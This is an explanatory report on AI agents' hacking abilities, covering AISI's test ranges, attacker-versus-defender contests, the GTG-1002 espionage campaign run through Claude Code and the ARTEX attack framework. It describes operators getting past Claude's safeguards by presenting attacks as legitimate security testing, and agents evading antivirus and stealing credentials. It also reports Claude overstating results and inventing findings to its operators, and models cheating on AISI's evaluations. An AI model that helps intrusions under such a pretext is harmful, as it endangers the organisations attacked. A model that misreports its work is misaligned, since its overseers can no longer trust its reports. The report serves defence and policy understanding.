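AISI built The Last Ones to resemble a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's published evaluation. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. These averages imply that it completed about 18 steps in its seven unfinished attempts, only about two more than Opus 4.6 averaged. Most of its lead came from the three attempts in which it got past the hard middle part and finished.

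By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished three of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so that result is little evidence of its skill with industrial machines. AISI allowed each run 100 million tokens, and scores were still rising when runs reached that limit.

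The Last Ones is an easy target. It has known weaknesses for the agent to find, no defensive software and nobody defending it, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### AgentCyberRange

Real networks also contain many machines that are useless to an attacker. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of ranges from Fudan University with 156 machines in eight networks. Only 43 lie on an attack route, and the other 113 are decoys. The agent receives the address of an entry point and tries to take over as much as it can, while a program checks for marker files on the captured machines. Some networks have antivirus software, some restart machines during the attack, and some have a simulated defender that reacts to noisy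 scans and repeated failed logins.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best, completing 31.7 percent of the tasks inside the networks, averaged over three attempts. Opus 4.7 completed 15 percent, not counting 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons. In a separate part of the test, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1 percent of 110 flaws in 15 web applications. It did better on flaws that took few actions to reach than on those that took several, such as logging in and opening the right page.

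A map of the network helped several of the agents very little. When Liu and colleagues also told the agents about specific flaws and leaked passwords, GPT-5.5's score inside the networks rose to 46.3 percent. It still failed more than half the tasks, so finding the flaws was not its only difficulty.

In one failure, the agents broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically, so they missed a password for the server where the company kept its source code. That code would have led them to a flaw in another application. A human tester would have searched the wiki for passwords. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, failed at the same tasks. The agents also kept touching honeypots, fake services that exist only to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. They coped better with antivirus software. When it deleted a malicious file, they could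 alter the file and regain access.

These scores probably understate what the models could do with more time. Each task ended after two hours or 500 steps, and later models have needed far longer to get through a difficult network. The ranges also leave out Windows domains, the groups of centrally managed computers that most large companies depend on.

### Attacking agents against defending agents

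RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of hacking ability should include defenders who fight back. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reported 20 such contests in June. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker and was told to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, the lead authors' company. The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attacker started, and the two then worked against each other for about five and a half hours.

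Half the contests took place on a simulated technology company's network of about 20 machines. Balassone and colleagues count all ten as wins for the attacker, which took over 2 to 12 machines each time. The other ten took place on a network from a military exercise, with about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency. The researchers count all of these as successful defences or draws. Each count includes a questionable case. On the company network, one attacker got no further than two firewalls, which does not meet the researchers' own definition of a compromise. On the military-exercise network, another attacker took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

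The layout of the networks and the handling of passwords explain most of the difference. On the military network, firewalls separated the segments, and attackers that tried tens of thousands of passwords could not get past them. On the company network, an intruder could move from one machine to the next, and the security tools still had their default passwords. In eight of the ten contests there, the attacker used a default password to take over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to manage the other computers. Commands sent through Velociraptor looked like the defender's own. Defenders that changed the passwords in advance limited the damage.

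Watching for the attacker helped much less. In the contest with the fastest detection, the defender noticed the attack after eight minutes and still lost 12 machines, including its own. In another, Opus 4.6 never noticed an attacker that took over the company's domain in 84 minutes. Defenders also harmed themselves. One tried to protect the workstations with a script, but the script left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. Another defender locked itself out of the machines it was guarding.

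The results come from one attacking model in one scaffold, and few real defenders get half an hour's warning. The time limit matters too. In an earlier study of the same networks, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an unopposed AI attacker took over the company network in about 4 hours and the military one in about 48 hours, spread over several sessions. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome of their contests, because the attackers had stopped finding new approaches and were repeating the same scans. Segmenting the network clearly slowed Opus 4.6 down, but because an unopposed attacker did eventually get through the military network, the contests do not prove that segmentation would stop it for good.

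### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder than The Last Ones. It is a hardened network, meaning one with strong, current protections. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, explains that the designers did not build in a route to the goal. They did not know whether an attacker could reach it.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and their rights, for the main corporate network, management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, the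 machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and automated software checks for malicious programs.

The agent started on an attacker's computer that was connected to the network but had no login for it. It had to obtain the hash of the main administrator's password in the research domain. Windows stores this hash instead of the password, and an attacker can often log in with the hash alone. The agent received no hints and had no internet access, so it could not look up published attacks.

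GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an even older model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

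Luck does not plausibly explain 12 successes in 12 runs, because a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would achieve that only about 5 percent of the time. The gap between the two generations is also much wider on Zero Energy than on separate tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra 100 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 percent on simulated network attacks, and 100 and 85 percent on finding and exploiting flaws. On Zero Energy, with a similar lead in basic skills, the newer model finished every run and the older model finished none.

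AISI also observed behaviour that it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. They used knowledge of network protocols, Windows internals and cryptography. By contrast, the agents in AgentCyberRange had failed largely because they did not put scattered clues together.

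### Which limits matter

An error in the range's router configuration could do the most to change the conclusion. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services and the servers that run Active Directory without first breaking into externally facing machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". Plenty of real attackers start from inside, for example with a stolen password, and the Astra models did not even have a login. The result is therefore still evidence of what a model can do after a break-in, but not of whether it could break in.

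The error also weakened the separation between parts of the network, the protection that held Opus 4.6 back in the June contests. It remains unclear whether the Astra models could cross a well-separated network. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from both outside and inside.

A security team, which the simulated networks lacked, could also change the outcome. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra that began at six in the evening would end after nine the next morning, so staff on duty overnight would have many chances to notice it and disconnect machines. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent at evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, so the newer model had improved less at hiding than at breaking into systems. But the defenders in the June contests often noticed the attacker and lost anyway. A security team would have to respond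 well and quickly, since the fastest run would have finished before midnight from the same start.

The effect of the missing Windows protections is harder to judge. AISI had turned off a group of them, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard keeps the login secrets of people using a computer in a separate part of memory, where an intruder who controls the rest of the system cannot easily read them. It would probably have closed some routes to the hash the models were after, but not all, because the hash is also in the central account database on an Active Directory server, which Credential Guard does not protect. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, but that probably matters less, since many companies are further behind with their updates.

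AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. This does not affect whether the models have the skill, but a criminal using the public versions would have to get around the safeguards to use it. That protection may not last, because the NCSC expects open-weight models with similar abilities during 2027.

Zero Energy also differs from most companies' networks. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins, which would require other attack techniques. It also lacks the careless users and forgotten old servers that would give an attacker more ways in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The 12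 successes out of 12 cannot be converted into a success rate against real companies.

The narrow goal probably matters little, because an administrator of the research domain can open most of what is stored there, though a thief would still have to find the valuable files and copy them out. Several other choices probably made the scores too low. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human adviser could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

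Models can also score well by cheating. In July, AISI reported finding this in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators have to check how an agent reached its goal as well as whether it did.

AISI concludes that both Astra models can "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path". It says a real attacker would still have to get past the models' safeguards, get into the network, and contend with defenders who watch and respond. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts, and that AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cybersecurity.

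Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. This is reasonable, because many of those networks lack protections that Zero Energy had. He says the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

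## A spying campaign run through Claude Code

More than a year before AISI published its Zero Energy results, a group of hackers used an earlier Claude model to attack real organisations. Anthropic noticed them in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing and banning their accounts, and disclosed the case on November 13. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

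Anthropic says with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave three reasons under oath at a US congressional hearing in December 2025, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The network that hid the operators' location left technical evidence, the targets matched those China is known to pursue, and the operators worked Chinese office hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking. Office hours are easy to fake, and Anthropic has not published the technical evidence, which would be the strongest of the three.

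### What people decided and what Claude did

The operators built a scaffold that kept track of each attack and gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code. They used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, to let Claude run network scanners and password crackers and control a web browser. Almost all of these tools were free and well known, and most of the code the group wrote itself was for connecting them.

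People chose the targets and presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. Claude then explored several targets at once and kept separate notes on each. At one organisation the group broke into, Claude mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems without step-by-step guidance.

To get in, Claude looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them. In Anthropic's example, it found a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an outsider send requests through a web server, which can often reach internal machines that the outsider cannot. Claude spent one to four hours finding the flaw, building the exploit, breaking in and starting to explore. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading Claude's report and approving the use of the exploit.

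Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Claude then used the flaw to reach one victim company's cloud systems, where it collected login keys and used them to move from machine to machine. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems. Operators reviewed the stolen logins and decided whether Claude could use them on the most sensitive systems.

Claude had the most freedom when it searched for data. In another of Anthropic's examples, it worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours, found the accounts with the most rights, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by its value to a spy. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Guru and colleagues describe a victim whose internal records Claude gathered and compressed by the tens of thousands, but a person directed the final download.

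Claude also wrote up each attack as it went, which let operators resume after a break or pass the work to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group gave other teams its access to victims' networks once it had the information it wanted. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks, so Anthropic's warnings to the victims may have mattered more.

### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

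Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's "tactical work", meaning individual steps such as scanning, writing exploits, testing passwords and sorting data. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic says people may have made only four to six critical decisions in each attack. Graham told Congress that Claude did roughly the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. He said the remaining 10 to 20 percent consisted of people reviewing Claude's output and telling it what to do next.

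Anthropic has not published a formula for the estimate, and it does not seem to be a simple share of working time. In the two examples with times, the human share is between 1 and 14 percent, depending on which ends of the time ranges are used. The estimate also gives no extra weight to important steps. Approving a break-in takes only a few minutes, but the attack stops without that approval. The figure also does not appear to include the work of building the scaffold, which the group had to do before Claude could attack anyone.

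The main evidence for the estimate is the volume and speed of the requests. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands in total, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing commands, but an ordinary scanner is just as fast. The speed therefore proves that a machine did the work, but is weak evidence that the machine made decisions. Claude's response to unexpected systems is better evidence of autonomy in Mayoral-Vilches's sense.

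In its shorter post, Anthropic calls the campaign the first large cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". Graham was more careful in his testimony, saying that the attack still fundamentally needed a person at several points and that Claude requested approval before it exploited a flaw, used stolen logins or took data. Claude was largely autonomous between these approvals, but the operators kept control of the campaign.

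### Invented findings

Claude often overstated its results to the operators and sometimes made data up. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. According to Anthropic, the operators therefore had to check every claimed result, which made the campaign less effective. Anthropic has not said how many findings were false or how long the checking took.

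Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A program can try a password, and it can test whether an exploit works, as in Heelan's experiment. GTG-1002's scaffold tested exploits by waiting for the attacked machine to send back a signal. Checking whether a document is secret or valuable is much harder to automate, because someone has to know what is already public. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray (2025) of the University of Melbourne suggests that Claude's false reports may explain why the group got into so few of its targets. That is possible, but strong defences would have had the same effect, and Anthropic has not explained why individual attacks failed.

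### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers or the signatures of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Murray points out that without them, an organisation could not find out whether GTG-1002 had attacked it too. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, one security consultant summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

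Anthropic has since partly answered this objection. Graham testified that the company had given the indicators privately to partners, including other AI developers. The account by Guru and colleagues describes the type of flaw, the kinds of keys that Claude stole and the systems it passed through, but it still includes no indicators that other organisations could search for. Anthropic included indicators for several later cases in its September 2026 report.

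Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had an interest in the story. BleepingComputer quotes the researcher Daniel Card as calling the report "marketing guff". Reporting that spies chose Claude also advertises its abilities, and Anthropic went on to argue that defenders need the same abilities. Graham used the case to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. By September 2026, Anthropic was also preparing to go public, according to WDBO.

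Graham's oath makes a deliberate falsehood less likely, but his testimony still comes from Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign and its techniques relies on Anthropic's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. No outside investigator or victim has publicly confirmed how much of the work Claude did. A later case has some outside support. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own report on a method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, and Anthropic says that Russian spies using Claude employed the same method. This makes Anthropic's investigations more credible in general, but it doesn't establish how autonomous GTG-1002 was.

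The third objection was that the group had used ordinary tools and achieved little with them. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Others compared Claude to Metasploit, a toolkit that hackers have used for decades without becoming much more dangerous. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the model did what attackers wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else got refusals and hallucinations.

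Tentler treats the figure as a success rate, but it describes who did the work, including work that failed. Anthropic agrees with Beaumont that the techniques were not new. The comparison with Metasploit is weaker, because Metasploit leaves most of the choices to its user, whereas Claude chose many of the steps itself and interpreted the results. AISI's tests have since removed most of the doubt that a model can link the steps of an attack, at least on a simulated network. Nobody knows the answer to Ars Technica's best question, which is whether the group would have got into more of the 30 organisations by working in the usual way.

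### The kinds of misuse that have grown

Criminals were using Claude Code in live attacks before Anthropic noticed GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks and steal data. It then studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. The extortionist was probably not a beginner, because they had given Claude detailed written instructions on which methods to use.

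A ransomware seller based in Britain is a clearer example of someone with little skill. The seller advertised packages on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, but seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. The same report describes North Koreans who held programming jobs at Western companies under false identities and apparently could not write basic code on their own. A Chinese group, by contrast, had expertise and used Claude mostly as an adviser and programmer during nine months of attacks on Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

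Counting these cases would not show a trend because they were selected, but Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts provides better evidence. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026. Attackers asked for less help with preparation and more with work inside a victim's network. Phishing fell by 8.6 percent and the development of attack tools by 12 percent, while searches for user accounts rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

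Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that criminals, activists and other spies now use GTG-1002's methods. Free attack tools provide much of the scaffold that the group had to build. The largest thefts in the report involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took the data of about 200 of its customers. The second affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

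Many of these extortionists did not need to understand the networks they robbed. They gave Claude a stolen login and a general goal, and Claude found the valuable data and wrote programs to copy it. In one case, it took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems.

A lone French-speaking activist tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The activist then built a search engine that exposed the names of people linked to a political movement. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These cases support Anthropic's view that a small team can now do what used to take a large one. They don't show that skill has stopped mattering, since both students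 were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

Russian spies, whom Anthropic links to the Midnight Blizzard group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Their AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if so. This weakens an early criticism of the GTG-1002 report, that existing defences would catch such attackers because they used familiar tools.

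People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not always more harmful. Anthropic found that the attackers had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and it found no malicious cyber operations on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model.

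## ARTEX, a free attack tool that runs on other companies' models

GTG-1002 had to write its own scaffold to attack with Claude, but since July 2026 attackers have been able to download one called ARTEX. It is an open-source penetration testing tool by a developer who goes by Autumn-27 on GitHub. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes it as an AI upgrade to ScopeSentry, a Chinese program that lists an organisation's machines and scans them for flaws. The developer says ARTEX was meant for authorised tests, but according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and spies were using it by August.

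An operator gives ARTEX a goal in plain language, such as getting administrator rights at a particular company. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it passes the goal to whichever outside model the operator has connected and runs the commands that model returns. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that a planner divides the intrusion into tasks for several agents, which keep a shared record of what they find. If one agent finds a password in a web page's code, for example, the planner can have another try it on the mail server while the rest keep scanning. This should help agents combine scattered clues, which many agents failed to do in AgentCyberRange.

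ARTEX can run on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The FBI notice says the most common choice in attacker-controlled copies was DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable and fairly cheap and showed no sign of refusing when the operator described the work as penetration testing. If Anthropic bans an attacker, they can therefore connect ARTEX to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that no company can shut off.

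The running costs can still be high. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times what AISI allowed for a whole run of The Last Ones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* notes that the attackers may have saved money by running the models on their own equipment.

### South Korean banks and ConnectWise

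In late September and early October, an attacker using ARTEX stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports 25,000 people affected at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. At one bank the attacker got in through a service brokers use to check on loan applications, and at another through a system for employees' mobile work.

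The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China who wanted money. This person left ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions in folders that anyone on the internet could open, and seems to have typed their personal details into one session. These mistakes fit the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out complex attacks, although a skilled hacker could also make them. South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

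The best-known victim is ConnectWise, an American company whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' systems. Its Cloud Backup service had standing access to those customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft says that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, obtained the credentials for ConnectWise's applications and could then sign in to customers' systems as those applications, without any user's password. Nobody has publicly explained how the group got the credentials.

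The FBI's first notice said the compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, each of which is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. The later text, which JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, says the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" that number. The correction matters because most of the attempts may have failed. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by October 16. A day later, Huntress counted more than 300 successes among almost 1,000 tenants that showed sign-in activity from the attackers' address. Microsoft points out in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) that even a successful sign-in does not prove that the attackers took data.

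Microsoft's post also says the group tried 2,900 sign-ins per minute against these tenants. It gives the same figure for the peak number of failures per minute in a separate attempt to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. That attempt produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. The stolen application credentials worked much better at a much lower speed, with just over 200 sign-ins in a little under four minutes.

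It is unclear how much ARTEX contributed to this part of the attack. Huntress saw sign-ins move through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and concluded that they came from "a script working from a target list". Attackers could write such a script without AI. Microsoft's findings on Storm-0940's other victims are better evidence of what ARTEX adds. The group had targeted hundreds of organisations since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that the group often got privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Most of the targeting failed, according to CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*.

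### Two hundred targets in eleven days

Another Chinese-linked group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, began using ARTEX on October 17. Over the next 11 days, it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single ARTEX installation. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

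CrowdStrike's report confirms that the group went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the company gave the news site CyberScoop a much higher figure of about 140 compromised targets. That figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attack succeeded, so the success rate could be anywhere from under 5 percent to about 70 percent. Even nine is more than the handful of organisations that GTG-1002 broke into, and Vapor Panda reached that number in less than two weeks.

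Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hostile groups, says a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX sometimes exceeded 1,500. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because an agent that guesses badly issues more commands than an expert who knows what to try. But National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the agents followed several routes at once and changed their approach when one failed.

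People still steered the attacks. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, which contained keys that had probably never been changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's login and read the mail. It found remote-access settings in one person's sent messages, then used another key from the operator to reach the internal network. The agent linked these steps, but it could not have begun without the operator's stolen files.

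Amazon got an unusually close view of other ARTEX users through the decoy systems it runs across the internet, some of which imitate services that sell access to AI models. Between October 3 and November 5, agents running on ARTEX searched for web applications that use such services, stole the keys the applications use to pay for them, and added the keys to a shared pool. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the agents used the stolen keys to pay for the models that looked for more keys. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold has to send the agent's notes with each one, and Amazon received these notes when agents sent requests to its decoys.

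The notes showed that people had set the order of countries to attack, told the agents to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and ruled out targets in mainland China. The notes also listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify the successes the agents reported, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Those reports should be treated with caution because Claude invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign.

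### What ARTEX makes easier

Before ARTEX, between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026), citing Amazon's investigation, reports that they got in by guessing weak passwords on management pages open to the internet, not by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. They then used settings taken from the firewalls to get further into some networks, but moved on to easier victims when a network was well protected. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* adds that their AI-written scripts often failed in unusual systems.

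The FortiGate attacker repeated one method across many targets, but ARTEX's agents can look for a different way into each organisation. This makes neglected systems more dangerous to own. The FBI's examples include partner and supplier portals, employee applications, old services and systems that support mobile apps. The South Korean banks lost data through systems of this kind.

Zhuo and colleagues expected cheap agents to make such systems worth attacking. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, agrees in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Agents make it practical to read one company's old web addresses, forgotten programming interfaces and past versions of its code. Unusual, home-made applications used to be safer because no scanner had a rule for them, but Roth thinks they have lost that protection.

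Attackers also find newly connected systems faster. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes a study in which Amazon's cloud business tracked attacks on its decoys. The median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attempt to exploit AI software on it fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. One intruder tried a login it had found on a decoy within ten seconds and took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Amazon has moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent but does not connect it with ARTEX.

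Suppliers are attractive targets because their customers' systems already trust their credentials. Storm-0940 obtained such credentials by breaking into ConnectWise. The FBI says AI agents can systematically map which organisations trust each other and attack the weakest. A person can do this too, but has to read through many accounts and permissions, most of which are no use to an attacker.

### What still limits it

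ARTEX is noisy because its agents send bursts of requests, try one login after another and sometimes create several accounts within seconds. Constantin (2026), in *FBI warns hackers are using AI agents against government and infrastructure*, notes that some also send the word "artex" with their requests, though attackers can replace it with something harmless. The noise helps defenders only if they react in time, and Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds but deciding to take an important system offline still takes an hour.

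Ordinary protections also stop some attacks. The FBI lists several cases in which security software on victims' machines blocked attempts to move to the servers that control a Windows network. Vapor Panda's operator evidently knew this could happen, since they told the agents to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software. A company that protects nearly all of its machines may therefore still lose its network through the few it missed.

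ARTEX also does not remove the need for people. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group says there is no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers divided the work with an agent, using CyberStrikeAI, a similar open-source tool. According to Kaspersky, the security company that investigated, they broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. After they deployed the agent, gaining control of the network's administrator accounts took three to four days. Part of that time was spent waiting, and moving between machines, collecting passwords and exporting a database took less than an hour.

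### After the removal from GitHub

Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on October 8, after reports of its use in attacks, and denied any part in them. Other people had already copied the code. Vapor Panda started using ARTEX nine days after the removal, and Storm-0940's sign-ins to ConnectWise's customers also came after it. Attackers have used one modified version, AntiFox, in thefts of cloud credentials. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) mentions another called ScopeWeaver and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO.

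Estimates of how many copies are running vary. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with ARTEX control pages open to the internet, the FBI cites more than 1,600 in early November, and Arete, a firm that helps victims of attacks, was later tracking about 4,100 addresses that might host it. The counting methods differ, so these numbers do not show growth. Some of the copies may also belong to honest testers. CrowdStrike's count of attacks by AI agents rose from about 45 in September to 126 in most of October. That count includes attacks made with other tools, and CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising such attacks, but there is no sign that the removal reduced them.

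The removal ended the developer's free updates, which would slowly make copies of ordinary software less useful. But an attack agent can improve without any change to its code, because its user can connect a newer model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the success rate of Cochise, a research tool for penetration testing, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared around the end of 2025.

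### The argument over publishing attack agents

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about when to publish things that attackers could use. Supporters of full disclosure think software makers neglect flaws until everyone can see them. Most companies prefer coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker privately and allows time for a patch. Both sides assume a publication concerns a particular flaw. With FreeBSD's 17-year-old flaw, for instance, the finders could notify a team and wait for a patch, and publishing the exploit after that did much less harm.

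An attack agent has no such team or patch. Its developer does not know which flaws it will find or whose systems they will be in. Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students penetration testing. Waiting 90 days to release ARTEX would not have made it safer, because nobody could have used the time to repair the flaws it later exploited.

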